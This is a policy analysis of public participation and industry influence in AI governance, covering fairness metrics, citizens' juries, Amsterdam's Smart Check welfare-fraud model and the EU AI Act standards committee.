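Honest applicants are equally likely to be flagged in either group, so by that test the system is fair. But a flag on someone from A is wrong almost twice as often as a flag on someone from B, so by another reasonable test it is biased against A. To raise B's share of wrong flags to 36%, the same as A's, while catching the same amount of fraud, the system would have to flag 90 of B's 800 honest applicants instead of 40. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that when groups have different rates of fraud, no imperfect system can give them the same rate of honest people flagged, the same rate of fraud missed and the same share of flags that are wrong.

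A standard can exactly define a test of whether an AI system protects honest applicants equally, or a test of whether its flags mean the same thing for everyone, and any competent laboratory could then run either one. Choosing between the tests means deciding which of these matters more. In *Standardised bias?*, Davis and Schmidt (2025) think the CEN and CENELEC committee arguably lacks the legitimacy to choose by itself, but may never reach consensus if it seeks one among groups with opposing interests. They note that two earlier documents on AI data and bias, which the committee approved as recommendations and specifications rather than full standards, avoided the question of what bias is.

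The draft's scope suggests one way of avoiding it again. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the German standards body, includes in its summary bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" according to their own specification of the system. The wording doesn't limit the standard to such bias, but it starts from what the vendor (the provider) and the city (the deployer, which uses the system) don't want, and applicants are neither.

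Public bodies with a legal mandate have sometimes made the judgment that a technical test leaves open. Napolitano describes an investigation in which the campaign group Global Witness measured a large gender gap in who saw certain job advertisements on Facebook. In 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and France's equalities regulator each decided that the gap amounted to discrimination.

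### What two juries made of accuracy and explanation

If the value judgments belong to the public, a committee needs to know whether ordinary people can make them. In February 2019, two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes them less accurate. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports their conclusions.

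Each jury had 18 members and met for five days. The organisers recruited them mainly through a job website, matched them to the English population on age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and paid each £500. A panel of three people with no stake in the outcome checked the materials for bias. Both juries heard the same presentations and then voted on three imaginary systems in four settings. The votes of all 36 jurors were:

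| System | Diagnosing strokes | Matching kidneys to patients | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: less accurate than a human expert, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| B: as accurate as a human expert, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| C: more accurate than a human expert, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

In medicine, very large majorities of jurors chose accuracy over explanation. They reasoned that accuracy saves lives and kidneys, and that patients mainly need to know they have a match. In recruitment, they gave accuracy less weight because they saw no single best candidate, and they thought an explanation could help a rejected applicant do better next time. In criminal justice, 17 of the 36 jurors thought it very important that a person receive an explanation, while only one thought so in the kidney case.

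The researchers had invented the accuracy levels to give the jurors a clear choice. This resembled Jeffrey's arrangement, in which the facts are fixed and only the values are left to settle, and it worked in medicine. In criminal justice, some jurors did not accept the facts as given. One wrote that accuracy mattered less because the data were so subjective, and another doubted that AI could detect someone's potential to reoffend. Their preference for explanation came partly from doubting the accuracy figures, as supporters of citizen judgment would expect.

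The choice of witnesses may partly explain the contrast between the settings. In the medical cases, jurors heard from a kidney patient and someone who supports stroke patients, but in the other two they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, who use such systems but are not subject to them. The two juries also differed on recruitment, with Manchester split six to six and 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors choosing B. Both juries had the same materials and witnesses, so that gap came from the jurors or their discussions.

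Professionals might have answered differently from the juries. In a survey of 170 physicians that van der Veer and colleagues cite, 88% preferred explainable AI, though they were not asked to give up accuracy for it. The juries' choice also reflects when it was made, since a chatbot can now produce fluent reasons for almost any answer, whether or not they reflect how it got there. The more lasting result is that the same people valued the trade-off between accuracy and explanation differently for different uses. Van der Veer and colleagues concluded that rules on explanation should vary by field. The juries informed guidance from Britain's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute.

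### Which parts of a standard separate

The parts of a typical AI standard differ in how much a committee can leave to measurement:

| Part | What a tester can check | What somebody has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Whether the system records the listed events | Which events justify keeping records about people |
| Data quality | How many records are missing or wrong | Whom the data should represent |
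| Accuracy | The error rate on a specified test | Which errors count, and how many are too many |
| Explanation | Whether the system gives reasons | How much accuracy to give up for them |
| Bias | The gap between groups on a given measure | Which groups, which measure and how large a gap |
| Risk management | Whether the provider set criteria and followed them | How much harm is acceptable |

Fact and value are easiest to separate in logging. Once CEN-CENELEC's draft covering logging, *prEN 18229-1* (2026), fixes which events a system must record, people with opposite politics will agree on whether it records them. Data quality involves both. The planned standard for datasets defines measures of correctness, completeness and representativeness, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI (prEN 18284)*. Counting wrong records is a technical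 job, but deciding whom the data should represent is a value judgment. A dataset can represent everyone who applied for welfare last year and leave out everyone too frightened to apply. For accuracy, explanation, bias and risk, the method of measurement can be separated from the acceptable level, and the dispute is usually about the level.

The Commission's checklist makes it awkward to write these levels into a standard. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and should also avoid interpreting legal requirements. A bias standard that sets a maximum gap between groups comes close to interpreting discrimination law, while one that sets no maximum leaves the choice to each provider.

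Older product laws avoided the problem because lawmakers chose the level themselves. Galvagna gives the example of a law that sets maximum noise levels in decibels for boats and other watercraft, leaving a standards committee to work out how to measure the noise. The AI Act instead requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Boats have few uses, but the Act covers systems for recruitment, policing and welfare, and the two juries' findings suggest that people would not want the same level of accuracy for all of them. Galvagna proposed that the Commission write specifications for the questions that standards leave open, or that a public benchmarking institute take them up. Either body could set a level for each use, but it would still have to decide whose losses to count and how much weight to give them.

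## Whether the input of citizens and affected people changes decisions

The two English juries gave clear answers about accuracy and explanation, but officials can ask for such answers and then do what they had already planned. Outsiders find this hard to detect because the meetings look much the same whether or not anyone intends to act on the answers.

### A ladder and a test

Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation in Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor neighbourhoods. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, ranked the ways officials involved residents by how much power the residents gained over the result:

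| Rung | What residents get | Arnstein's label |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Full management of a programme | Citizen power |
| 7. Delegated power | Most of the seats where decisions are made | Citizen power |
| 6. Partnership | The power to bargain with officials | Citizen power |
| 5. Placation | A chance to advise, while officials keep the right to decide | Tokenism |
| 4. Consultation | A chance to give opinions, with no assurance that anyone will act on them | Tokenism |
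| 3. Informing | Information, often with no way to reply | Tokenism |
| 2. Therapy | Sessions meant to correct their own attitudes | Non-participation |
| 1. Manipulation | Seats on committees that officials use to win their support | Non-participation |

One of Arnstein's examples is a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, about where to put six small playgrounds. The neighbourhood was half black and half white, but the city proposed four playgrounds for the white district and two for the black one. When black representatives objected, an official gave a long technical explanation of land costs. The residents, most of whom did not understand it, endorsed the plan. Federal observers could see that the available money allowed a fairer split. A vendor's explanation of error rates could have the same effect on a room of welfare claimants.

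Arnstein calls the ladder a simplification. Neither officials nor residents form a single bloc, and she thought the real world might need 150 rungs.

The ladder also ranks participation by formal power, so it can understate influence. In Denver, planners assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. Residents replied that the same shopkeepers gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, which few others nearby would do. The planners dropped the education programme and agreed to create credit institutions instead. The ladder counts this as consultation, its fourth rung, although it changed the policy. Likewise, a citizen panel that only advises can rise no higher than placation, even if parliament always follows its advice.

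A usable test for tokenism therefore has to look at what happened as well as who held power. Four questions cover most of it:

- Who set the question? People who may comment only on how a system works can't say that the city should do without it.
- Who could overrule the answer?
- Did the person who overruled or accepted it give reasons?
- What changed between the plan before the input and the plan after it?

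No single fact proves that participation was tokenistic. A minister can have good reasons for rejecting a panel's advice, and people with a real chance of changing a decision will sometimes fail to change it. The evidence of tokenism is strongest when officials could overrule the participants' advice, did so without explanation and left their plan unchanged.

### Denmark's consensus conferences

In the Danish conferences, about fifteen lay people question experts and write a report. The conferences have a good reputation for influence, though parliament was free to ignore them. After a 1987 conference on gene technology in industry and agriculture, parliament decided not to fund work on animals in its research programme. After a 1989 conference on food irradiation, it ruled out irradiating any food except dry spices. Sclove also credits conferences of the late 1980s with limits on the use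 of genetic screening by employers and insurers. But Sclove wanted the United States to adopt the method, and even he says that the conferences were not meant to affect policy directly.

For *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (1998), Joss surveyed members of the Danish parliament by post and interviewed some of them in depth. He concluded that the conferences help elected representatives to assess technology but can't do it for them, and that they are more likely to be effective where civil society is strong and articulate. According to Sclove, the members Joss interviewed generally appreciated the conferences, and several took the reports down from their office shelves to show him.

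Those interviews show that members knew and valued the reports, but members may still have voted with their party. The conferences may also have had some influence outside parliament. By 1995 about 35% of Danes had heard of them, and the Danish Board of Technology had subsidised more than 600 local debates on biotechnology. In the early 1990s the Danish company Novo Nordisk reconsidered its research strategy after a lay panel criticised engineering animals to suit industrial farming but supported genetic engineering to help treat incurable diseases.

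Being appreciated did not protect the Board from losing its state funding. Ganzevles and van Est (2012) report in *TA Practices in Europe* that it received about 10 million kroner (€1.4 million) a year from the state. In November 2011, a parliamentary committee negotiated a larger research budget and paid for part of it by abolishing this grant. The extent of the Board's support, in parliament and abroad, became clear only afterwards. A private foundation took over its work in June 2012, with around €1 million to cover the transition and an expected turnover half that of the old Board. Politicians can't abolish the foundation, but it has to find clients who will pay for its work.

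### Genetically modified crops and an asteroid

Britain held a much larger exercise in the summer of 2003, when the government had to decide whether farmers could grow genetically modified crops commercially. The government paid for a national debate called GM Nation, and an independent board ran it. The debate included about 675 meetings and collected nearly 37,000 feedback forms. The board reported widespread unease and little support for growing the crops soon. Most participants had chosen to attend, and a national survey by Nick Pidgeon and colleagues that year found more ambivalence than the meetings had suggested.

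In March 2004, the government refused to allow modified beet and oilseed rape but approved one type of modified maize, subject to conditions. These decisions matched the results of field trials, which had found that growing the beet and rape was worse for wildlife than growing conventional varieties, and that growing the maize was better. The debate had pointed towards refusing the maize, but the government followed the trials. Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it a few weeks later, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. British farmers therefore grew none of these crops commercially, as most participants in the debate had wanted. The debate was not the direct reason, though it may have encouraged the government to attach strict conditions.

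NASA held a smaller exercise in November 2014, when nearly 200 people met in Phoenix and Boston for day-long forums on its plans for asteroids. The network of universities and museums that Sclove had proposed in 2010 organised them. NASA was choosing between capturing a whole small asteroid and taking a boulder from a larger one, so that astronauts could visit the rock near the Moon. In March 2015 it chose the boulder, mainly because that mission would test more of the technology needed to reach Mars. Since NASA's engineers had their own reasons for the choice, participants who had preferred the boulder could not have known whether the forums had influenced it. The Trump administration cancelled the mission in 2017.

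### Patients who vote with the scientists

All these participants could only advise. But in 1995 the US Department of Defense gave breast cancer survivors with experience as advocates a vote alongside scientists on the panels that score proposals for its breast cancer research programme.

Researchers can therefore measure the advocates' direct influence by calculating each proposal's score with and without their votes. Andejeski, Bisceglio and colleagues (2002) did this for more than 2,000 proposals in *Quantitative Impact of Including Consumers in the Scientific Review of Breast Cancer Research Proposals*. The advocates' votes left the final score unchanged for about three-quarters of the proposals. When they did change it, they improved it more often than they worsened it. A companion survey of panel members, *Benefits and Drawbacks of Including Consumer Reviewers* (Andejeski, Breslau and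 colleagues, 2002), found that some scientists had feared advocates would sway the scoring.

Advocates may change a panel's scores little partly because scientists outnumber them. CDMRP's *Consumer Inclusion in Breast Cancer Scientific Peer Review Panels*, a presentation by the office that runs the programme, reported that organisers assigned each panel one advocate who had served before and one newcomer. If two advocates sit with thirteen scientists, they have to score a proposal 0.75 points away from the scientists' average to move the panel's average by 0.1. The presentation also reported that similar features of a proposal influenced both groups. If advocates and scientists already agree, the advocates' votes will change little, even if everyone takes them seriously.

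The calculation also leaves out any influence the advocates had through discussion. If an advocate persuades six scientists to change their scores because a trial demands too much of its patients, removing the advocate's own vote will not reveal that influence.

*Exploring the potential role of community engagement in evaluating clinical and translational science* comes closer to measuring this effect. The researchers sent the same proposals, with the same initial scores and comments, to two panels, one made up only of scientists and one that also included community members. Both panels discussed four of the proposals, and for all four they described the strengths and weaknesses differently and reached different scoring decisions. But two panels of scientists might also have disagreed, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the community members.

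### Amsterdam's welfare council

Smart Check, Amsterdam's model for scoring welfare applications for possible investigation, is unusually well documented because the city gave journalists the model and ran tests for them. Staff began designing it in 2019 but did not present it to the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their representatives, until autumn 2021. By then the city had decided what kind of system to build, and the council could respond only to that plan.

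The council still objected after two more meetings. According to openresearch.amsterdam, besides finding the intrusion disproportionate, it thought that treating year of birth as a risk factor was discriminatory, and it opposed the city's use of algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control. In March 2022 it advised the city to stop and took no further part.

The city removed age and some other variables but continued the project. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and Deloitte had all approved it. Paul de Koning, who managed the later pilot, told reporters in an account published by the Pulitzer Center that the council would never have supported the project because there was "too much emotion in that group". But the council had given reasons that the city could have answered, including the low rate of fraud.

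The technical tests began that May. The city ran the model on about eleven months of past applications, and investigators re-examined those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch ones. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. However, a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, at 39.6% against 33.3% for non-Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

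To do so, the analysts changed how much each past case counted in the training data. For example, among people whose applications had deserved investigation, they gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened. In internal tests, the model also seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

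The live pilot in 2023 covered nearly 1,600 applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, and women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged.

Elected city councillors had learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, thought the city was informing them rather than asking them. The project team wanted about another year to improve the model. In early November, the outside adviser Hans de Zwart recommended ending it. Later that month, the alderman, Groot Wassink, explained that he stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed with him on 17 April 2024.

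According to the city's account, citizen participation played a "crucial role" during development. That is fair for the choice of variables, since the developers removed age from the model after the Participation Council objected to it. The evidence that the council's advice ended the project is much weaker. The alderman acted twenty months after the advice and gave bias as his reason. If the pilot had treated every group equally, the council's objection to investigating so many people for so little fraud would have been just as strong, but the city would probably have continued, as it had in 2022.

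On 24 January 2024, two months after the pilot ended, the city council abolished the Participation Council. In its official notice, the city said an evaluation had found that the system was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The notice does not mention Smart Check, and there is no evidence in the record that the city was punishing its critics.

Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) created a successor council of six to twelve benefit recipients and people from organisations that represent them. The city executive appoints the members and the chair. It must give the council timely information and staff support, and must expressly weigh any advice that arrives on time. The council normally has six weeks to advise, with one possible extension of four weeks, and the executive may ignore late advice. The rules do not themselves require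 written reasons for rejecting advice. They also bar former members of the old council, to give new people a turn, so members who attended the Smart Check meetings cannot serve on the new one.

The public record of the project is also incomplete. *Researchworthiness*, the official Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, lists the model as out of use but does not explain why the city stopped using it. The entry, last changed in September 2025, still states that the model picks out applications for investigation better than staff do.

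### Consultations run by AI companies

Amsterdam's officials answered to an elected council, whereas an AI company that consults the public usually chooses the question, runs the process and decides what to do with the result.

Claudia Chwalisz leads DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies. In a talk summarised in DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*, she criticises how laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta consult the public. She says the laboratories control the agenda, often exclude important questions and are not bound by the public's input. She also says their methods fall short of established democratic standards, because some consultations take place only online, draw on narrow samples or exclude people who know nothing about AI. She asks whether a company can ever commission genuine oversight of itself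 in this way, or is only seeking legitimacy.

Cohen and Suzor add evidence from interview studies of people who work on AI. Companies tended to ask for quick input on narrow matters, such as a user interface or a single policy, and seldom involved the public in deciding what to build. Companies may leave out the most contentious subjects, deliberately or not, because those are most likely to disrupt their business.

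In Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 experiment, about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. They could say how the chatbot should behave, but Anthropic did not ask them whether to build more powerful models or when to release them, and the company was free to discard their answers.

The companies reply that these are early experiments and that some have already changed their products. In March 2024, Anthropic said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights, drawn from this experiment, to the rules it used to train Claude 3. In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people around the world to judge possible answers from its models and compared their judgments with its own rules for how the models should behave. It changed some rules, declined to change others and published its reasons.

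This reply answers the charge that public input changes nothing. The disability principle is a small result for such a large exercise, but anyone can trace it from the public to the model, which isn't possible for NASA's decision about the boulder. OpenAI also published its reasons for refusing some changes, which is more than the rules for Amsterdam's new advisory council require. Chwalisz herself calls such experiments important building blocks.

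The reply does not answer the complaint about the agenda. Companies can reasonably say that they can't hand the final decision to a panel because they are legally responsible for what their models do. Governments say much the same about their own panels, but voters can remove a government. A company could meet part of the objection by letting an independent body choose the questions and participants, and by promising in advance to publish a reply to each recommendation. The company would still make the final decision, but it could no longer keep awkward subjects off the agenda.

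### Why it is hard to show that participation caused a decision

Suppose a citizen panel recommends banning a technology and parliament then bans it. An observer initially thinks it equally likely that parliament always follows the panel and that it ignores the panel. If parliament had a 70% chance of passing the ban without the panel's advice, the ban raises the observer's probability that parliament followed the panel from 50% to only 59%. If that chance was 10%, the probability rises to 91%.

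The most informative cases are those in which officials dropped an existing plan after hearing from the public, as with the Denver education programme and Smart Check's age variable. The Danish decisions on irradiation and animal research are harder to interpret, because it is unclear how parliament would have voted without the conferences. Governments may also convene panels mainly on subjects where they are already willing to act.

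The people who report on whether public input changed a decision often have a stake in the answer. Organisers want to show that their method works, and a city that has cancelled an unpopular project may like to credit its residents. Influence can also go unnoticed. An official who expects claimants to object may drop a plan before showing it to them, and a panel's argument may reappear years later in the speech of someone who has forgotten where it came from. Lars Klüver, the director of the Danish Board of Technology, did not want all its projects judged by their relevance to parliament. He described them as ways for people to learn from one another and begin to change their minds, which is a reasonable aim, but success is very difficult to measure.

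Better records would help show whether input changes decisions. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, an American research funder, has patients, other stakeholders and scientists score proposals, discuss them, and then give final scores. *Unique Review Criteria and Patient and Stakeholder Reviewers* (2018) used the institute's data to study how much each kind of reviewer influenced scores and funding, and whether discussion brought reviewers closer to agreement. A city could similarly ask its officials to write down what they intend to do, and why, before they meet claimants, and then compare those notes with the final decisions.

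### What goes with real influence

With so few cases, any pattern is tentative, but timing seems to matter. Denver's residents spoke while planners could still replace the programme, whereas Amsterdam's council first saw its system after staff had been designing it for two years. How organisers frame the question also matters. *The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France* compares a Swiss conference on electricity with a French one on genetically modified food, both held in 1998, and concludes that how democratic such a conference is depends heavily on its initial framing.

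Specific requests also did better than sweeping ones. Amsterdam's developers could delete a variable and Anthropic could add a principle without giving up the project. A request to stop threatens people's budgets, careers and plans, and Amsterdam stopped only after its own tests had gone badly. Officials may therefore truthfully point to small changes they accepted even though they refused the main demand.

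Participants also need help and allies. Arnstein thought that the influence of residents who could only advise depended on the quality of their technical assistance and on how well their community had organised to press its demands. Joss's finding about civil society is similar. Amsterdam's welfare recipients had experienced advocates, but the city's analysts had the data that eventually stopped the project. With their own analyst and access to the test results, the recipients could have challenged the model on its accuracy and bias as well as on principle.

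For the welfare committee, this means hearing claimants before the city chooses a system, and letting them question whether the city needs one. The alderman should then reply in writing to each recommendation by a fixed date. She may still reject their advice, but they will know why and can take the matter to the elected council while there is still time to change the decision.

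## How well the arrangements resist capture

A duty to reply in writing helps people whose advice an official has rejected, but it does much less to limit the influence of a company whose staff wrote the draft that everyone else is commenting on. Capture is hard to prove from the result alone, since vendors may like a rule because it is good. Better evidence comes from who had the time and information to shape the rule, and from what happened when the vendors' interests conflicted with the purpose of the law.

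Sometimes officials leave people out. The European Commission's 2021 guidelines tell its staff to consult widely so that particular groups can't skew the conclusions. *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026), a report for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, argues that the Commission consulted far too narrowly on Omnibus I, a law that cut companies' duties on sustainability reporting and due diligence. It describes a few closed-door consultations in which large companies and firms linked to the United States were over-represented. The committees that write AI standards are open to anyone who joins a national standards body, so influence over them is exerted in less visible ways.

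### Routes to capture

The fullest account of these routes is Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, and several of the insiders it interviewed stayed anonymous. But Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of the European AI standards committee, agreed on the record that large corporations usually have more resources than non-profits.

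Much of that advantage is staff time. Natalia Giorgi, who represented the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) in this work, said that collecting everyone's comments while taking part in meetings was a full-time job. In late 2025, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the experts drafting the risk management standard were working through more than 400 "reconsideration requests". At 15 minutes each, that is more than 100 hours of work on one draft. Unlike a large vendor, a claimants' association with two part-time staff can't assign an employee to it. An officer on one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the text.

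Companies also know more than anyone else about how their systems work, and may be the only ones with error rates from live use. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, described how drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it. If the committee adopts most of that text, the company can comply with few changes, while its competitors have to make many.

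Control of the agenda can matter before a committee meets. More than a third of the European AI standards under development closely resembled existing texts from the international bodies ISO and IEC. Corporate Europe Observatory found a named editor for seven of those international texts, and six of the seven worked for companies. Civil society organisations that take part in the European work have no automatic right to attend the international meetings.

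Hidden affiliations make a few independent opinions look like many. At European meetings, participants hear only a speaker's name and country. One expert recalled hearing people from seven countries make very similar points, and later realising that they "all have the same line manager". If seven independent people are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 71% of the time. If all seven repeat their manager's view, they are right only as often as the manager, but the others in the room count that one opinion seven times.

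Money affects who can attend, because experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels. Companies can also gain goodwill by hosting or sponsoring meetings. Microsoft co-hosted the committee's plenary meeting in its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) notes that a national standards body chooses the venue and that a university in Bath hosted the meeting after Dublin. Nobody has shown that either company's hospitality changed a clause. Outside the committee, technology is among the industries spending more than ever to influence EU decisions, according to AFP's report in Digital Journal, *Record lobby cash shapes EU pro-business agenda, campaigners say* (2026).

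### Where each view is weakest

The weak point of weighting is the choice of seed questions, the test questions that determine each group's influence. A vendor can gain influence without bribery by persuading the organiser to ask mostly about error rates. If the questions are about systems already in use, the vendor can also look up the answers in its own logs, and would then earn a high score through access to data rather than good judgment. The city can reduce this risk by asking about results that nobody has yet, such as next quarter's pilot, and collecting the data itself.

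Balancing can fail when members are placed in the wrong interest category. When a draft needs two-thirds of the votes, four vendors on a committee of twelve can't block it by themselves. But if two members in "general interest" seats are consultants whose main client is a vendor, and they vote with the vendors, the vote is six to six and the draft fails, even though the committee has formally kept to its limit on vendor seats. Under the American rules described earlier, a consultant is normally counted in the sponsor's category, but that helps only if the committee knows who the sponsor is.

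When the committee divides questions among groups, vendors can gain a great deal by changing which group decides a question. Claimants may have the final say on whether wrong flags cause serious harm, while researchers decide what counts as a wrong flag. If the researchers leave out people who made a paperwork error, the count could fall from eleven to five, as in the earlier pilot example. Even if they chose that definition in good faith, the claimants would never get to judge the harm to the other six. Shrishak thinks industry won its most important victory this way, by convincing legislators that a social issue was a technical one.

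Citizen panels are hard to lobby directly because nobody knows who the members will be until the draw, and members have no career to protect afterwards. Pressure therefore shifts to the people who write the briefing material and choose the witnesses. For example, five witnesses can disagree sharply about how to test a fraud-detection system and still all assume that the city needs one. The Danish steering committees, which included opposing sides, were a sensible guard against this, but the 2003 conference still heard no ecological economist.

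When the judgments are kept apart, officials can quote only the part of the report they like. Vendors can also pad the report. If three institutes they fund each submit an assessment, the alderman sees four perspectives in favour of self-assessment and one against. A busy reader may be swayed by the count even though nobody is voting. Lobbyists can also focus on the one official who makes the final choice.

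Of the five views, balancing has by far the longest record in AI standard-setting, and the European committee is the best-documented case.

### Two counts of one committee

JTC 21, the joint committee in which CEN and CENELEC write the harmonised standards for the AI Act, publishes no list of members. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public pages and found 143 people who said they took part or were clearly described by others as involved. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from academia and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American corporations, including four each from Microsoft and IBM.

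The European Commission accepted at the time that most participants came from industry, though it put the membership at more than 200. Thirteen months later, it cited a newer questionnaire in its reply to the European Ombudsman and wrote that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

| | Corporate Europe Observatory | The committee's questionnaire |
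|---|---|---|
| Date | Published January 2025 | Launched March 2025 |
| People covered | 143 people with a public link to the committee | Experts who answered |
| Source of each person's interest | Employer or role shown online | The expert's own answer |
| Result | 55% from companies or consultancies | More than half from civil society, authorities, academia or independents |
| Where the results are | Public | On an online platform for participants |

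Both results could be accurate for the people they cover. A self-employed consultant may well call herself independent, but the campaigners counted consultants with companies. If they had counted every consultant in their sample as independent, the companies' share would have been 38% instead of 55%.

Uneven response rates could have the same effect. If half of 110 industry experts and four-fifths of 90 other experts answer a questionnaire, the replies come from 55 industry experts and 72 others, so industry's share appears to be 43% when it is actually 55%. Counts based on public profiles may instead overstate industry's share, because consultants and corporate standards managers have professional reasons to advertise their work. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect such a bias, but it acknowledged that its list was incomplete and that it could not confirm every membership.

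The questionnaire might settle the matter if the committee published the response rate and the categories. ETUC's newsletter described the questionnaire's topics, including stakeholder interests and the time people could commit, but gave no figures.

Neither count measures influence. National standards bodies vote on drafts, and industry makes up more than half of the national AI committees in France, Britain and the Netherlands, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Only two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society. A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch, and Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation has to present the agreed national position but usually has a good deal of influence over it.

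### Why the affiliations are not public

The platform that JTC 21 uses records which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations. Officials answered in August that they had no document listing them. The committee's code of conduct also forbids participants from revealing who said what, or who a speaker works for, without the speaker's consent.

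The Commission says that personal data protection and copyright prevent wide release of the membership list and minutes, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell the finished standards. Anyone who wants to see the documents can join a national body, but one non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that getting access that way took nine months.

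Engineers may speak more freely if their employers can't read what they said, but a committee can keep remarks confidential and still disclose who its members work for. The French, British and Dutch bodies already publish enough about their AI committees for outsiders to count the company representatives, so data protection is a weak reason for withholding the same information about JTC 21.

The secrecy is also odd given the legal status of the standards. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest requires their disclosure. The Commission argues that a draft becomes part of the law only when the Official Journal cites it. In October 2026, the Journal cited the first standard for the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management. The Commission's argument can no longer justify withholding that standard's text, but it can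 still justify withholding the minutes and membership lists that would show how the text came about.

### The case for industry expertise

The Commission defends industry's large role partly on practical grounds. Turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes people who build AI systems, and companies will be the main users of the standards. Officials told JTC 21's plenary in November 2025 that a shortage of technical expertise had caused much of the delay. Excluding industry's engineers would worsen that shortage.

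The Commission also says that other safeguards limit companies' influence. Seven of its officials follow the committee as observers, and it reviews each standard before citing it. The best evidence that these safeguards work is the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard. An expert who sat on both the international and European committees described a "big push" from American technology companies to adopt it for the AI Act. European experts insisted on going through it line by line, and the Commission ruled it unsuitable. The dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year, and some participants suspected that companies had wanted the delay, though none offered proof.

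This is a good argument for including industry, but it doesn't justify giving it a majority or anonymity. Engineers also have no special knowledge of what discrimination or a stopped payment does to people. Galvagna thinks standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights.

To bring a wider range of knowledge into standard-setting, the EU funds four organisations to take part. On average, the consumer body ANEC receives €1.37 million a year, the environmental coalition ECOS €833,000 and the trade union confederation ETUC €366,000. The small-business body SBS has received €1.65 million. The total of about €4.2 million covers every kind of European standard, from toys to machinery. If a full-time expert costs €100,000 a year, ETUC's grant pays for fewer than four people.

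The organisations have no votes, but they hold some useful positions. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and ETUC chairs its task group on inclusiveness. SBS leads the working group responsible for the standards on quality and risk management. SBS's role protects small firms against large ones, but a small vendor of welfare software would still benefit from a lenient test. ECOS mostly monitors the AI work.

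### A small drafting group and a new regulation

By October 2025 the standards were so late that the governing boards of CEN and CENELEC took what they called an exceptional measure. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts "for information and final comments" before the usual public enquiry. If the national bodies approved a draft at enquiry, it could skip the Formal Vote, and JTC 21 would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version.

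The faster process could let a standard take effect with a serious flaw that a claimants' organisation had pointed out during the enquiry. A smaller drafting group also makes it more important to know who the drafters are, and the experts already active in the work are likely to be those whose employers could spare them.

*Speed vs Safety* (2025), a note by the law firm CMS, reports that the accelerated drafts mainly covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, where members were struggling to agree. Several members warned that the measures would undermine consensus. CEN and CENELEC replied that they had consulted the EU-funded stakeholder organisations and that the enquiry remained open to everyone. The boards wanted the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, but the public consultation on the bias standard began only in October.

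In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems should apply once supporting tools such as standards were available, or by fixed dates at the latest. Under such a rule, companies whose employees help write the standards can postpone their own obligations by writing slowly. People who worry about capture therefore have reason to want faster work as well as to distrust shortcuts.

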